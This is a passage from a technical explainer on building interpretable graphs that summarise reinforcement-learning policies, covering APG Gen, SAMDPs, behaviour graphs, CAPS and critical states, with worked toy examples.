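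One of at least two ways to fix this is to look further ahead. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents an algorithm that judges each possible first split by how well an ordinary tree, built one split at a time, performs after it. On some data, this algorithm classifies nearly every case correctly, while the ordinary method does barely better than guessing. In the robot example, it would split on the key first because splitting on the lock afterwards works so well.

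The other option is to add features that combine two existing ones. Zien and colleagues' importance measure allows this because it works for any function of the input. A feature for "the key fits the lock" has an importance of 4, and APG Gen would split on it immediately. However, 15 features form 105 pairs, so adding a combined feature for each pair gives 120 features. The upper bound on the running time is quadratic in the number of features, so it becomes 64 times as large.

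### Explaining a single decision

The splits also produce a description of each node, made up of its action and the feature values that led to the node. A recorded state belongs to the node if and only if the policy takes that action there and the features have those values. In the workshop's four-node graph, for example, the third node contains exactly the states in which the agent makes item 4 and already has item 3.

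Topin and Veloso use these descriptions to explain individual decisions. They call a feature relevant to a state if the algorithm used it to create the state's node. Changing a relevant feature would move the state to another node, and they add that the agent is oblivious to changes in the other features. With the arrows included, the explanation for state 0010 would be that the agent makes item 4, that having item 3 matters and having item 2 doesn't, and that the agent will make item 1 next and finish. In the three-node graph, the same state has no relevant features, and item 3 and item 1 are equally likely to be made after item 4. The threshold therefore affects how a decision is explained as well as the size of the graph.

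The list of relevant features also omits item 4, which matters in 0010 because the agent would make item 1 instead if it had item 4 as well as item 3. Sorting by action has already moved all states with item 4 to other groups, and a feature that doesn't vary within a group can't cause a split. Item 3 is on the list, but it affects only what happens after the current action, since the agent makes item 4 with or without it. The claim that the agent is oblivious to features not on the list can therefore hold only among states with the same action.

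In their published example, a world with eight items, Topin and Veloso describe one node as all states in which the agent has items 2 and 3. The agent makes item 1 there, and items 2 and 3 are exactly the prerequisites for item 1, so a human operator can check the agent's behaviour against the rules of the world. The splits alone could not provide a description this complete. An optimal agent makes item 1 only if it has both prerequisites, so neither feature varies within the "make 1" group and the algorithm could not have split the group on them.

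One way to get such descriptions is to list every feature that has the same value in all of a node's states. For the third node in the workshop, this adds that the agent lacks item 4 and item 1, though it lacks item 1 in every unfinished state. If the record is small, some features may be constant only by chance.

The algorithm can also start with all states in a single group. The introduction to Topin and Veloso's paper describes it this way, while their pseudocode first sorts the entries by action. In the workshop, item 3 has an importance of 1 across all eight unfinished states and item 4 has an importance of 0.5. At a threshold below 0.5, the algorithm splits on item 3 first and then on item 4 in both halves. This produces the same four nodes, but each description now includes both items and no longer needs to mention the action. The disadvantage is that states in the same node may not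 share an action, and they often won't in worlds where different actions lead to the same value.

Topin and Veloso also suggest using the whole graph to look for common routes and loops, and to check that the agent ignores features that shouldn't matter. A feature's absence from the graph is only weak evidence that the agent ignores it, because its importance may have been below the threshold, or its effects may have cancelled out like those of the key and the lock.

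### What the method requires

Few environments describe their states in yes-or-no features, so someone usually has to convert them. Zien and colleagues mention two common methods, which are to turn each category of a feature into its own binary feature, and to turn a number into a series of binary features for whether it is below certain cut-offs. The value function can still use the original state, because APG Gen needs the binary features only to assign entries to groups. But the choice of cut-offs limits what the graph can show. If the only cut-off for a car's speed is 50 km/h, no split on speed can separate 60 from 120. More cut-offs allow finer distinctions but increase the running time. In their survey, Milani and colleagues, including Topin and Veloso, suggest that future work could relax the assumption of binary features.

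The policy has to be deterministic because the algorithm sorts states by the one action the policy takes in each. For policies that randomise, Topin and Veloso suggest averaging the action probabilities over the states in a node, but their paper covers only the deterministic case. McCalmone and colleagues object that the graphs can quickly become too large with random policies and in larger environments, although the graphs grew slowly in Topin and Veloso's own tests.

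The values should also be accurate. Topin and Veloso calculate them by value iteration, which updates the value of every state until the values stop changing. A neural network only estimates them. If it gives 0000 a value of −3.2 and 0100 a value of −2.8, item 2 has an importance of 0.2 in the group that contains just these two states. A threshold of 0.1 would then split them for no good reason. The threshold ε has to be larger than the errors in the value function but smaller than the differences that matter, and some errors may be larger than some of those differences.

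Finally, the table that assigns states to nodes contains only states from which the record has a usable move. Suppose the only recorded move from 0011 is an early attempt to make item 2. The algorithm drops this entry because the trained agent would make item 1, so the move from 0010 to 0011 leads to a state without a node. One can place such a state by checking which action the policy takes there and comparing the state's features with the node descriptions, but this can go wrong, as it did for 0010 when the algorithm split on item 2. McCalmone and colleagues describe the method as an attempt to memorise state-action pairs. That seems too harsh for a node whose description correctly covers many unseen states, but it fits a graph that the algorithm has split until each node contains only a few states.

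McCalmone and colleagues also criticise the lack of written labels, which they say leaves only the shape of the graph to interpret. The "if and only if" descriptions partly answer this objection if the features have names such as "has item 3", but they help much less if the features are cut-offs on sensor readings.

*ATA* (2025) still describes it as hard to build APGs that are both easy to understand and faithful to the policy. It trains the agent on abstract states from the start so that the clusters are larger and all states in a cluster share an action. This gives up one of the main advantages of APG Gen, which can explain an agent without changing how it was trained.

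## Grouping states by the network's activations

APG Gen needs yes-or-no features, but an agent that plays a video game from the screen receives only an array of pixels, and no single pixel means much. The agent's network condenses the screen into a few hundred numbers, its activations, and calculates the value of each action from them. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) grouped game states by these activations to produce the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), an early automatic summary of a deep agent.

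The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN takes the last few frames of a game and estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The activations come from the last layer before the output, so two states with identical activations have the same action values and the same action. States with merely similar activations can still differ in action if two actions have nearly equal values.

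### Four models of one policy

Zahavy and colleagues distinguish four ways to model the same policy.

| Model | Nodes | Arrows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | single states | single actions | too many nodes, and long paths |
| Semi-MDP (SMDP) | single states | skills | too many nodes, and someone has to identify the skills |
| Aggregated MDP (AMDP) | clusters of states | single actions | paths are still long |
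| SAMDP | clusters of states | skills | depends on good clusters |

A skill is a stretch of behaviour that can last several steps. It is defined by where it can start, which policy the agent follows and when it stops. Trained agents rarely come with a list of their skills, which makes an SMDP hard to build. The SAMDP gets its skills from the clusters, so a skill starts when the agent enters cluster i and ends when it reaches another cluster j.

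Suppose the agent in the workshop starts with nothing, one cluster contains the states without item 3, and another contains the unfinished states with item 3. The agent makes item 4 and then item 3, which takes it to the second cluster after two steps with a total reward of −2. It then makes item 4 again and item 1, which finishes the task after two more steps with a total reward of −1. The SAMDP has two arrows, each with probability 1, and their rewards add up to −3, the correct value of the starting state.

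An ordinary Markov chain on the same two clusters would be wrong about how long a run stays in the first cluster. Half of the moves from that cluster stay inside it, so a run in the chain could remain there for one step or for ten. The SAMDP avoids this by counting only departures and recording the average length of each skill separately. Its arrows are exact if every visit to a cluster leads to the same next cluster, even if the states inside have different actions. However, the graph no longer shows that the agent makes item 4 before item 3.

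### Fetching a ball and coming back

Zahavy and colleagues use a gridworld to show how much clusters depend on the numbers that describe each state. An agent has to reach a ball in a maze and return to where it started. Its state is (x, y, b), where x and y are its coordinates and b changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches the ball. The routes to and from the ball overlap, so clusters based only on the coordinates mix states from both routes.

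A simplified version with one corridor shows the effect. The corridor is divided into a left, a middle and a right cluster, with the ball at the right end. The agent goes from left to middle to right, then back through the middle to the left. It leaves the middle once in each direction, so the graph gives each arrow out of the middle a probability of 1/2. A reader would conclude that the agent often turns back before reaching the ball, which it never does.

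The solution is to change the coordinates before clustering:

φ(x, y) = (x, y) if b = 0, and (2L − x, y) if b = 1

where L is the width of the maze. If L = 10, the square (3, 2) stays at (3, 2) on the way out and moves to (17, 2) on the way back. This is like unfolding the maze along its right edge. The corridor now has separate clusters for the middle on the way out and the middle on the way back, and every arrow has probability 1.

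Adding b as a third coordinate would probably not be enough, because a distance-based clustering method would treat reaching the ball as a change no larger than moving one square. Multiplying b by a large number would work, but both approaches require someone to know in advance that b matters. For Atari games, Zahavy and colleagues rely on the network to have learned a suitable representation by itself. The gridworld example isn't evidence that it did, because they wrote that transformation by hand.

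### From game frames to a graph

For each game, Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 states and 512 activations for each one. A companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), reports that the agent chose 5% of its actions at random during recording. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduced each state's 512 activations to 50 numbers. A method called t-SNE then placed each state on a two-dimensional map.

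t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each state i, it turns the distances to all other states into probabilities:

P(j | i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summing over all k ≠ i

The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each state. Baram and colleagues set it to 30. t-SNE also computes probabilities for the points on the map, weighting two points at distance d by 1/(1 + d²). It then moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible. This function falls off slowly, so points that aren't close neighbours can spread out instead of crowding together in the middle.

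Each state then has three numbers, its two map coordinates and the network's estimate of its value. Zahavy and colleagues rescale all three to have the same variance and group the states with a version of K-means. Ordinary K-means assigns each state to the nearest of K cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its states and repeats. This ignores the order of the states, so an agent near a boundary can seem to jump back and forth between clusters. The modified version also considers the w states before and the w states after each state:

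cluster of xₜ = the i that minimises Σ ‖xⱼ − μᵢ‖², summing over j from t − w to t + w

where μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. Suppose there is only one coordinate, the centres are at 0 and 10, and the agent passes through 1, 2, 6, 2 and 1. Ordinary K-means assigns the 6 to the second cluster for a single step. With w = 1, the states 2, 6 and 2 have a total squared distance of 44 from the first centre and 144 from the second, so the 6 stays in the first cluster. The rule is equivalent to averaging the states in the window and choosing the centre nearest to that average. It removes flicker, but it can also remove short events that matter.

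The probability on the arrow from cluster i to cluster j is its share of the recorded departures from i. The length of the skill is the average number of steps from entering i to leaving for j, and its reward is the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

over visits that last k steps. Zahavy and colleagues ignore skills shorter than two steps and delete arrows with a probability below 0.1. This makes the graph easier to read, but a mistake that follows one visit in eleven would disappear from it.

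The Atari emulator is deterministic, and so is the agent apart from its random actions. If a node has several outgoing arrows, the cause is either those random actions or the grouping of states with different futures. With a 5% chance of a random action at each step, a 20-step skill has a 64% chance of including at least one. The graph doesn't show which cause is responsible, so its probabilities don't measure how often the trained agent would take each route without random actions.

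### Choosing among candidate graphs

K-means can give different results each time it runs, and someone has to choose K and w. Zahavy and colleagues therefore build many graphs and compare them on four criteria:

- Inertia is the sum of squared distances from each state to its cluster's centre. Low inertia means that the states in a cluster are close together.
- Entropy measures how unpredictable the next cluster is. It is −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, where |Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of moving from i to j. A cluster that always leads to the same next one adds nothing.
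- The intensity factor compares moves that leave a cluster with moves that stay inside it. A low value means that skills last longer. (Baram and colleagues invert the ratio and look for a high value.)
- Value error compares the values implied by the graph with the network's estimates.

They tried 15 to 25 clusters and values of w from 1 to 7, because graphs outside this range seemed too cumbersome or too simple to analyse. They ranked the 77 resulting graphs on each of the four criteria and chose the one whose worst rank was best.

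Improving a graph on one criterion can make it worse on another. A graph with one node has zero entropy and no departures, but its inertia is as high as it can be. Baram and colleagues found a similar trade-off for w in Breakout, where small windows gave compact clusters with complicated transitions and large windows gave looser clusters with simpler transitions. None of the four criteria measures whether the states in a node share an action, so a graph can score well on all of them and still group states in which the agent does different things.

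### What the Atari graphs showed

Besides building graphs, Zahavy and colleagues examined the t-SNE maps by hand. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position, and looked at individual frames and saliency maps. They extracted the features from the frames with code written for each game. Most of their detailed findings come from this manual work. These findings concern agents from around 2016 and are weak evidence about current ones.

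In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The researchers found by hand that the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then keeps the ball above the bricks, where it scores quickly and safely. Once the agent entered the three tunnel-digging clusters, it didn't leave until it had finished the tunnel. Colouring the map by time also revealed a weakness when few bricks were left, as the ball kept bouncing along the same path without hitting any.

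Zahavy and colleagues report that the automatic graph recovered most of this structure, although they compared the two sets of clusters by eye. An earlier workshop paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), used 20 clusters and selected its graph by entropy alone. The algorithm found the groups and the arrows between them, but a person still had to recognise what the agent was doing in each group. One node had a single main exit, and the average of its frames clearly showed the agent digging the left tunnel. Two others had more exits and blurred average frames, so the agent's behaviour there was harder to identify.

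In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Saliency maps and frames showed that it sometimes treated divers as enemies and shot at them. The manual analysis also showed that it never explored the bottom of the screen or held more than two divers. None of these findings comes from a SAMDP. Zahavy and colleagues built one for Seaquest to test whether it could help end unpromising games early, but they don't show its graph.

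In Pacman, the agent collected the bonus bricks in the four corners in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right and top left. The researchers found this by examining the clusters by hand and plotting when the agent collected each brick. They also found the network gave low values to states with a visible bonus box, even though the box is worth 100 points. During training, all rewards above 1 counted as 1, so the box was worth no more than an ordinary brick. The automatically generated graph had few arrows, and most of its nodes corresponded to one area of the maze. This is consistent with a fixed route, but doesn't establish the order in which the agent collected the bricks.

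### Clusters that t-SNE creates or hides

The SAMDP's nodes depend on a t-SNE map, which can be misleading. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with almost no separation between the clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator of P(j | i) by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. For example, if points are at distance 1 within a cluster and 2 between clusters, adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to about 10.05 and 10.20, so the clusters practically disappear but the map stays the same.

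t-SNE can also make the opposite error and mix points that are separate in the original data. Bergam and colleagues generated two clusters totaling 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them correctly. Adding one point at the average of all the others destroyed the separation on the map. In a dataset of 5,050 financial users, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. This error may be the more serious one for a policy summary, because a few unusual states before a failure could end up in a node with ordinary states.

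It is hard to say how much this affected the Atari graphs. Bergam and colleagues built many of their examples to break t-SNE, and earlier theory shows that it preserves clusters that are sufficiently well separated. Reducing the data with PCA first, as Zahavy and colleagues did, removes the exact invariance, but in further experiments, datasets with very different degrees of clustering still produced similar maps after PCA.

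Distortions in the map affect the arrows somewhat less, since their probabilities come from recorded moves. If a node nearly always leads to one other node in the record, that remains true even if the map exaggerates the gap between them. But having few arrows is weak evidence of real skills. Consecutive frames look alike, so almost any grouping of similar frames gives nodes with few neighbours. Random groups lack this continuity, so it is less impressive that the selected graph outscored 10,000 random ones.

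An alternative is to build the grouping into the network during training, as Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) do in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. They do this partly because earlier t-SNE analyses were unstable and needed a lot of manual annotation. Because the grouping happens during training, the method is less useful for explaining an already-trained agent.

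*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) groups states without using the agent's network. It trains a separate network to compress game images and clusters the results by similarity and time. Each node shows an image that this network generates from the cluster's median, instead of an average of many frames. The method can compare agents of different types because it needs only their recorded games. But its clusters reflect what the screen looks like, and two similar screens can require different actions. In Seaquest, for example, a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver on board, and the agent loses a life if it surfaces without one.

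### Missing history and hidden skills

Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that a SAMDP need not be Markovian, meaning the next node may depend on more than the current one. In the corridor with overlapping routes, whether the agent goes left or right from the middle depends on where it came from. Following the arrows one at a time can therefore produce routes the agent never takes, such as going back and forth between left and middle.

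A prefix tree avoids this problem by giving each sequence of clusters its own node. "Left, middle" and "left, middle, right, middle" are then different nodes, and each has one exit. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) offer such trees as an alternative to their usual graphs. The disadvantage is that the tree grows with the number of different orders in which the agent visits the clusters.

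The SAMDP also includes little information about what happens during a skill, as Baram and colleagues point out. An arrow has a start, an end, an average length and an average reward, but no actions. Two arrows might stand for the same behaviour in different parts of the game, and the model cannot detect this. The clusters alone define the skills, so any mistakes in the clusters carry over to the skills.

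### Activation graphs for robots

Bauer and colleagues use a similar method to summarise recordings of robot arms. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the graph needs only a trained policy and recordings labelled as successes or failures. They take activations from the part of the network that processes observations, average them over short time windows and reduce them with UMAP, a relative of t-SNE. They then group the results into nodes with k-means and count the transitions between nodes to draw the arrows. Extra nodes for the start, success and failure show which behaviours tend to end in failure.

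They also tested whether the policy's own activations are a good basis for clustering. On three robot tasks, they compared the boundaries between clusters with the moments when the gripper opened or closed, a rough sign of a change of stage. The score combines missed and false segments and has a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.226 for the policy's activations, 0.132 for readings of the robot's own position and movement, and 0.113 for a general-purpose image network. This supports Zahavy and colleagues' choice to use the agent's activations, although all three scores are low.

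The case for reducing the activations first is weaker. The policy's activations scored 0.264 without any reduction, compared with 0.254 with PCA and 0.160 with UMAP. Bauer and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because there were only three tasks, with large differences between them. They still use UMAP because its graphs looked the most legible. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP had some of the same problems as t-SNE, though adding a single point did less damage.

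The graphs estimated a robot's progress through its task better than a small neural network trained on the same activations. Across 43 datasets, the correlation between estimated progress and the true order in time averaged 0.945 for the graphs and 0.769 for the network. This suggests that the nodes follow real stages of a task. However, the comparison favours the graphs because their estimates are designed to rise steadily with time within each node, which automatically puts those moments in the right order.

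Bauer and colleagues also use a model that handles both images and text to caption each node from sample frames, a step that Zahavy and colleagues did by eye. Bauer and colleagues expect such models to become good enough at dividing a recording into stages to replace clustering.

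## Clustering first and labelling afterwards

Average frames and captions suit agents that receive images, but many agents receive a few numbers instead, such as a car's position and speed. CAPS, by McCalmone and colleagues, groups such states first and then describes each group with predicates. These are yes-or-no statements that the user writes about a state, such as "the car is moving right". The predicates don't affect the nodes or the arrows, so a poor predicate can make a label worse without changing which states share a node.

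McCalmone and colleagues present clustering before labelling as an advantage over the SAMDP, because they say the SAMDP's clusters depend on hand-made features. This criticism applies better to the gridworld, which uses a hand-written transformation, than to the Atari games.

### Telling real points from fake ones

CAPS needs fewer than 500 recorded steps. The example command that McCalmone and colleagues give with their code records three runs. Each entry contains the state, the action, the next state, the value of the state and the entropy of the policy there:

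H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

As in the SAMDP, entropy measures unpredictability. Here it measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is, so it is 0 if the agent always takes the same action. For deterministic policies, CAPS instead records the difference between the highest and lowest action values.

*Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction* (Liu, Xia and Yu, 2000) introduced the clustering method, CLTree. A decision tree normally learns to separate examples of different classes, but recorded states have no classes. CLTree labels them all "real", adds fake points spread evenly over the same space, and trains a tree to separate the real points from the fake ones.

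Suppose a record contains 100 positions between 0 and 10, half of them spread over 0 to 2 and half over 8 to 10. Of 100 fake points, about 20 fall in each of these ranges and 60 in between. A cut at 2 leaves 50 real and 20 fake points on the left, and a second cut at 8 separates out the 60 fake points in the middle. The two remaining regions are the clusters. *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011) explains that CLTree scores cuts with a purity measure adapted to this task, based on the relative densities of the regions.

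Neighbouring states can require different actions, so clustering by density alone would capture behaviour poorly. McCalmone and colleagues therefore include the action and the value in the clustering. This helps with the robot that carries a red or blue key to a red or blue lock. The states in which it walks forward have a value of either −1 or −9, so a single cut on the value separates the two groups, which APG Gen failed to do.

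CLTree can also separate states that the agent treats alike. In the workshop, the digit for item 2 is always 0 or 1. If the fake points can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, only fake points will lie in the gap, and the tree may cut there even though item 2 makes no difference to the agent. If the fake points are also limited to 0 and 1, and each unfinished state occurs once, a cut on item 2 gains nothing.

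The clusters are nested, so a user can move up the tree to merge nodes or down it to divide them. By default, a score that weighs accuracy against size determines the height. K-means doesn't allow this kind of adjustment, because its clusters for K = 15 need not be subdivisions of those for K = 14. In the workshop, though, merging can bring back the misleading arrows out of "make item 4".

The environments in the original tests have at most eight numbers per state, so they don't show how well CAPS would cope with pixels.

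### Actions on the arrows

APG Gen writes the action in the node, which works only if all the states there share one. CAPS writes it on the arrow, next to the probability. Suppose the workshop agent mistakenly makes item 2 one time in ten whenever it has items 3 and 4, and 0011 and 0111 occur equally often in the record. Their node then has three arrows:

| Action | Probability | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
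| make 1 | 0.90 | end |
| make 2 | 0.05 | the node without items 3 and 4 |
| make 2 | 0.05 | the same node |

However, a node with several actions is ambiguous. The agent may choose between left and right at random in every state, or it may always go left in half of the states and always go right in the other half. CAPS counts actions over the whole cluster, so the probabilities are 1/2 in both cases, and a deterministic agent can look random. The recorded entropies could distinguish the two cases, because they would be close to 0 in every state only in the second.

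The small record also limits accuracy. With 500 steps and ten nodes, an average node has 50 entries. If the entries were independent, an action the agent takes 1% of the time would have about a 60% chance of being missing from such a node, and an arrow of probability 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.07. Consecutive steps tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a different problem. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023), the journal version of the CAPS paper, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues observe that drawing an arrow for every possible action would make the graph hard to read, while dividing the actions into ranges can lose a lot of information.

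### From predicates to a label

Before CAPS can label the nodes, the user sorts the predicates into groups in which no two can be true at once. "Moving left" and "moving right" belong in the same group. The algorithm then does the following for each node:

1. It checks which predicates are true in each recorded state.
2. It keeps every predicate that is true in more than a share β of the states.
3. It joins two kept predicates from the same group with "or".
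4. For two kept predicates from different groups, it calculates their correlation across the node's states. It joins them with "and" if the correlation is above a threshold δ, and with "or" if it isn't.

The workshop node in which the agent makes item 3 contains the states 0001 and 0101. Suppose the user has written "has" and "lacks" predicates for items 2, 3 and 4. At β = 0.6, the algorithm keeps "has item 4" and "lacks item 3", which is what a reader needs. At β = 0.4, it also keeps "has item 2" and "lacks item 2", because each is true in half of the node's states. The label then includes "has item 2 or lacks item 2", which is true of every state in the workshop.

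The "lacks" predicates are necessary because the algorithm builds labels only from predicates that are true. Without them, the label at β = 0.6 would be "has item 4", which also fits the states in which the agent makes item 1.

McCalmone and colleagues write that the threshold β guarantees at least some relevant description, but whether it does depends on its value. If a node's states are spread evenly over five mutually exclusive positions, each position predicate is true in 20% of the states, and a threshold of 0.2 or more removes the position from the label. A lower threshold admits more alternatives. Two mutually exclusive predicates can't each be true in more than half of the states, so a label can join predicates from the same group with "or" only if β is below 0.5.

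Someone also has to program the predicates for each new environment as a class in the code, and a predicate such as "moving slowly" needs a definite speed limit. Liu and colleagues concede that words such as "slowly" and "quickly" are subjective. *From Actions to Words* has a language model write the whole summary, but its method also assumes that someone supplies functions that turn states and actions into text.

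### Labels that are always true

CAPS adapts its labelling from Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). Their system describes a robot's policy in words and answers questions from the people who work with the robot. It can handle hand-written control rules as well as learned policies.

According to McCalmone and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's method includes a predicate only if it is true in every state of the region it describes. They compare the two methods on Cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The labels, slightly shortened, are:

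| CAPS | Hayes and Shah |
|---|---|
| pole upright; cart moving left or right; cart on the left or in the middle | none |
| pole upright or stabilising to the right; cart moving right; cart in the middle | pole not falling left; cart moving right; cart in the middle |
| pole upright or stabilising to the left; cart moving left; cart in the middle | cart moving left |

A single exception removes a predicate from Hayes and Shah's labels. If a predicate is true in 98% of a region's states, it has a 36% chance of being true in all of 50 independently drawn states, and a chance below 2% for 200 states. This agrees with McCalmone and colleagues' observation that the method often finds nothing in common among a region's states, especially with more data.

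The comparison may understate what Hayes and Shah's method can do. Liu and colleagues note that the full method uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which finds a short logical expression that covers a set of states. Such expressions can contain "or", so the full method may be able to describe some regions whose states share no predicate. Liu and colleagues leave the algorithm out because its time and memory grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

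The CAPS labels are fuller but less reliable. If each row describes one cluster, the last cluster contains at least one state in which the cart isn't in the middle, because Hayes and Shah's label would otherwise include "in the middle". The CAPS label doesn't show this exception. An easy fix would be to print the share of the cluster's states that satisfy each predicate, as in "in the middle (94%)".

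The phrase "moving left or right" gives the reader very little information, since it excludes at most a cart that stands still. Leaving it out would indicate just as well that direction doesn't define the node. "On the left or in the middle" is more useful because it excludes carts on the right.

The labels also overlap. A state in which the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle, moving right, fits both the top label and the one below it. The clusters don't overlap, so the state belongs to only one node, but a reader can't tell which from the labels.

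### When "or" is the wrong word

For yes-or-no predicates, the correlation depends on three shares. Let fᵢ and fⱼ be the shares of states in which predicates i and j are true, and fᵢⱼ the share in which both are. Then

ρ = (fᵢⱼ − fᵢ fⱼ) / √( fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) · fⱼ(1 − fⱼ) )

This measures whether the predicates are true in the same states more often than their separate shares would predict, but choosing a label requires knowing how often they are true together.

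| Each predicate true in | Both true in | Correlation | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of states | 81% | 0 | or |
| 30% of states | 30% | 1 | and |
| 100% of states | 100% | undefined (0/0) | unclear |

These results assume that δ is between 0 and 1 and β is below 0.3. The rule joins predicates with "or" when "and" would be right for 81% of the states, but uses "and" when it is right for only 30%. In the 90% case, "or" is logically correct for 99% of the states, but most readers would take it to mean that the predicates are alternatives. The formula gives no answer for two predicates that are always true, where "and" is correct. Joining predicates from different groups with "and" whenever fᵢⱼ is high would avoid both problems.

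The published Cartpole labels don't seem to follow the printed rule. "Moving right" and "in the middle" both appear in one of Hayes and Shah's labels, so both are true in every state of that cluster. Their correlation is therefore undefined, but CAPS still joins them with "and". All three CAPS labels use "or" within groups and "and" between them.

That format is easier to read, but it doesn't show which predicates occur together. Suppose CLTree has separated the robot's fitting keys from its non-fitting ones by value. Each node contains red and blue keys and red and blue locks in equal numbers, so at β = 0.4 both nodes get the label "key red or blue, and lock red or blue". The clusters are correct, but the labels don't distinguish them. Listing whole combinations, such as "red key and red lock, or blue key and blue lock", would fix this but make the labels longer.

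### Critical states

CAPS outlines some nodes in red because the agent's choice there seems especially important. The idea comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. On an empty motorway, it hardly matters whether a self-driving car speeds up or slows down a little. If the car in front brakes hard, it has to slow down at once, and that makes the state critical. Huang and colleagues propose two tests, each with its own threshold t:

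H(π(·|s)) < t

maxₐ Qπ(s, a) − averageₐ Qπ(s, a) > t

The entropy test selects states where the agent strongly prefers a few actions, and the value test selects states where a random action would be much worse than the best one.

For policies that randomise, CAPS averages the entropy over each node's states and marks the lowest 10% of nodes as critical. McCalmone and colleagues call this percentage arbitrary. Because the cutoff is a percentage, a graph of ten nodes has about one critical node even if the agent's choices never matter much.

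For deterministic policies, CAPS compares the best action with the worst, as HIGHLIGHTS does, rather than with the average. This comparison can't distinguish a state with one bad action from a state with one good action, but a comparison with the average can. Suppose a state has ten actions. If nine are worth 0 and one is worth −10, the gap between best and worst is 10 and the gap between best and average is 1. If one is worth 0 and nine are worth −10, the gap between best and worst is still 10, but the gap between best and average is 9.

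The entropy and value tests can give opposite results. Suppose the workshop agent makes its one-in-ten mistake only in 0011. The value test still ranks 0011 as the most critical state. But the agent's entropy is about 0.33 in 0011 (with natural logarithms) and 0 in every other unfinished state, so the entropy test ranks 0011 as the least critical. Low entropy means that the agent acts consistently, so the entropy test won't mark a state in which the agent sometimes takes a good action and sometimes a disastrous one, although a user would particularly want to know about such a state.

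Huang and colleagues found the value test more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. They also warn that ordinary training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. They gave their own agents an extra reward for acting randomly, so that the agents would act consistently only where it mattered. The agents that CAPS explains may not have been trained with such a reward.

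Marking critical states can help users notice a wrong action, but they may overlook a missing mark. In a study with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues showed people sets of critical states from the game Pong. Seeing a wrong action in a critical state clearly lowered their trust in the agent. Their ratings of the agent did not change significantly when the set left out a critical state or included one that didn't belong.

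### The Mountain Car graph

In Mountain Car, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to swing back and forth first. A state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. McCalmone and colleagues use ten predicates. Five describe the position, from "high up on the left slope" to "high up on the right slope", and five describe the direction and speed.

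The route through the graph starts at the bottom of the valley, where the car is moving slowly right and the agent alternates between all three actions. Once the car has enough momentum, it reaches a node that CAPS marks as critical, high on the left slope. The agent nearly always stops accelerating there. The car then rolls back down, climbs quickly up the right slope and reaches the goal.

This summary is helpful for someone who expects the car to drive straight at the hill. It explains why the car goes left at all, which a list of actions for separate states would not.

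The start is harder to interpret. The car gains energy only if the engine pushes in the direction it is already moving, so random pushes would build momentum poorly. The agent may follow a sensible rule that depends on the exact position and speed, and the node may group states where that rule gives different actions. The label "at the bottom and moving right slowly" is too coarse to reveal such a rule.

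The graph can't show that the strategy is optimal, although McCalmone and colleagues call it that. By the same reasoning about energy, accelerating right on the way down from the left slope should be faster than rolling. The red outline only means that the agent is consistent there.

### Forcing a different action

A graph of what the agent does can't explain why it doesn't do something else, so Liu and colleagues add counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if the agent acted differently. They take a critical node, force the agent to choose another action there and then let it follow its normal policy again. They summarise the result by how many steps the agent needs to finish and how likely it is to fail.

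In the workshop, suppose the user asks why the agent doesn't make item 2 when it has items 3 and 4. The node contains two states, 0011 and 0111, and the agent's normal action would finish the task in one step from either. Making item 2 from 0011 wastes the materials, and the agent needs five steps to finish, counting the forced one. From 0111, the forced action changes nothing, and the agent finishes in two steps. The average for the node is 3.5 steps, which is wrong for both states. The agent doesn't fail in either case because it can always start again.

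With the workshop's rewards, the number of steps gives no information beyond the action value, but is easier for people without a background in reinforcement learning to understand.

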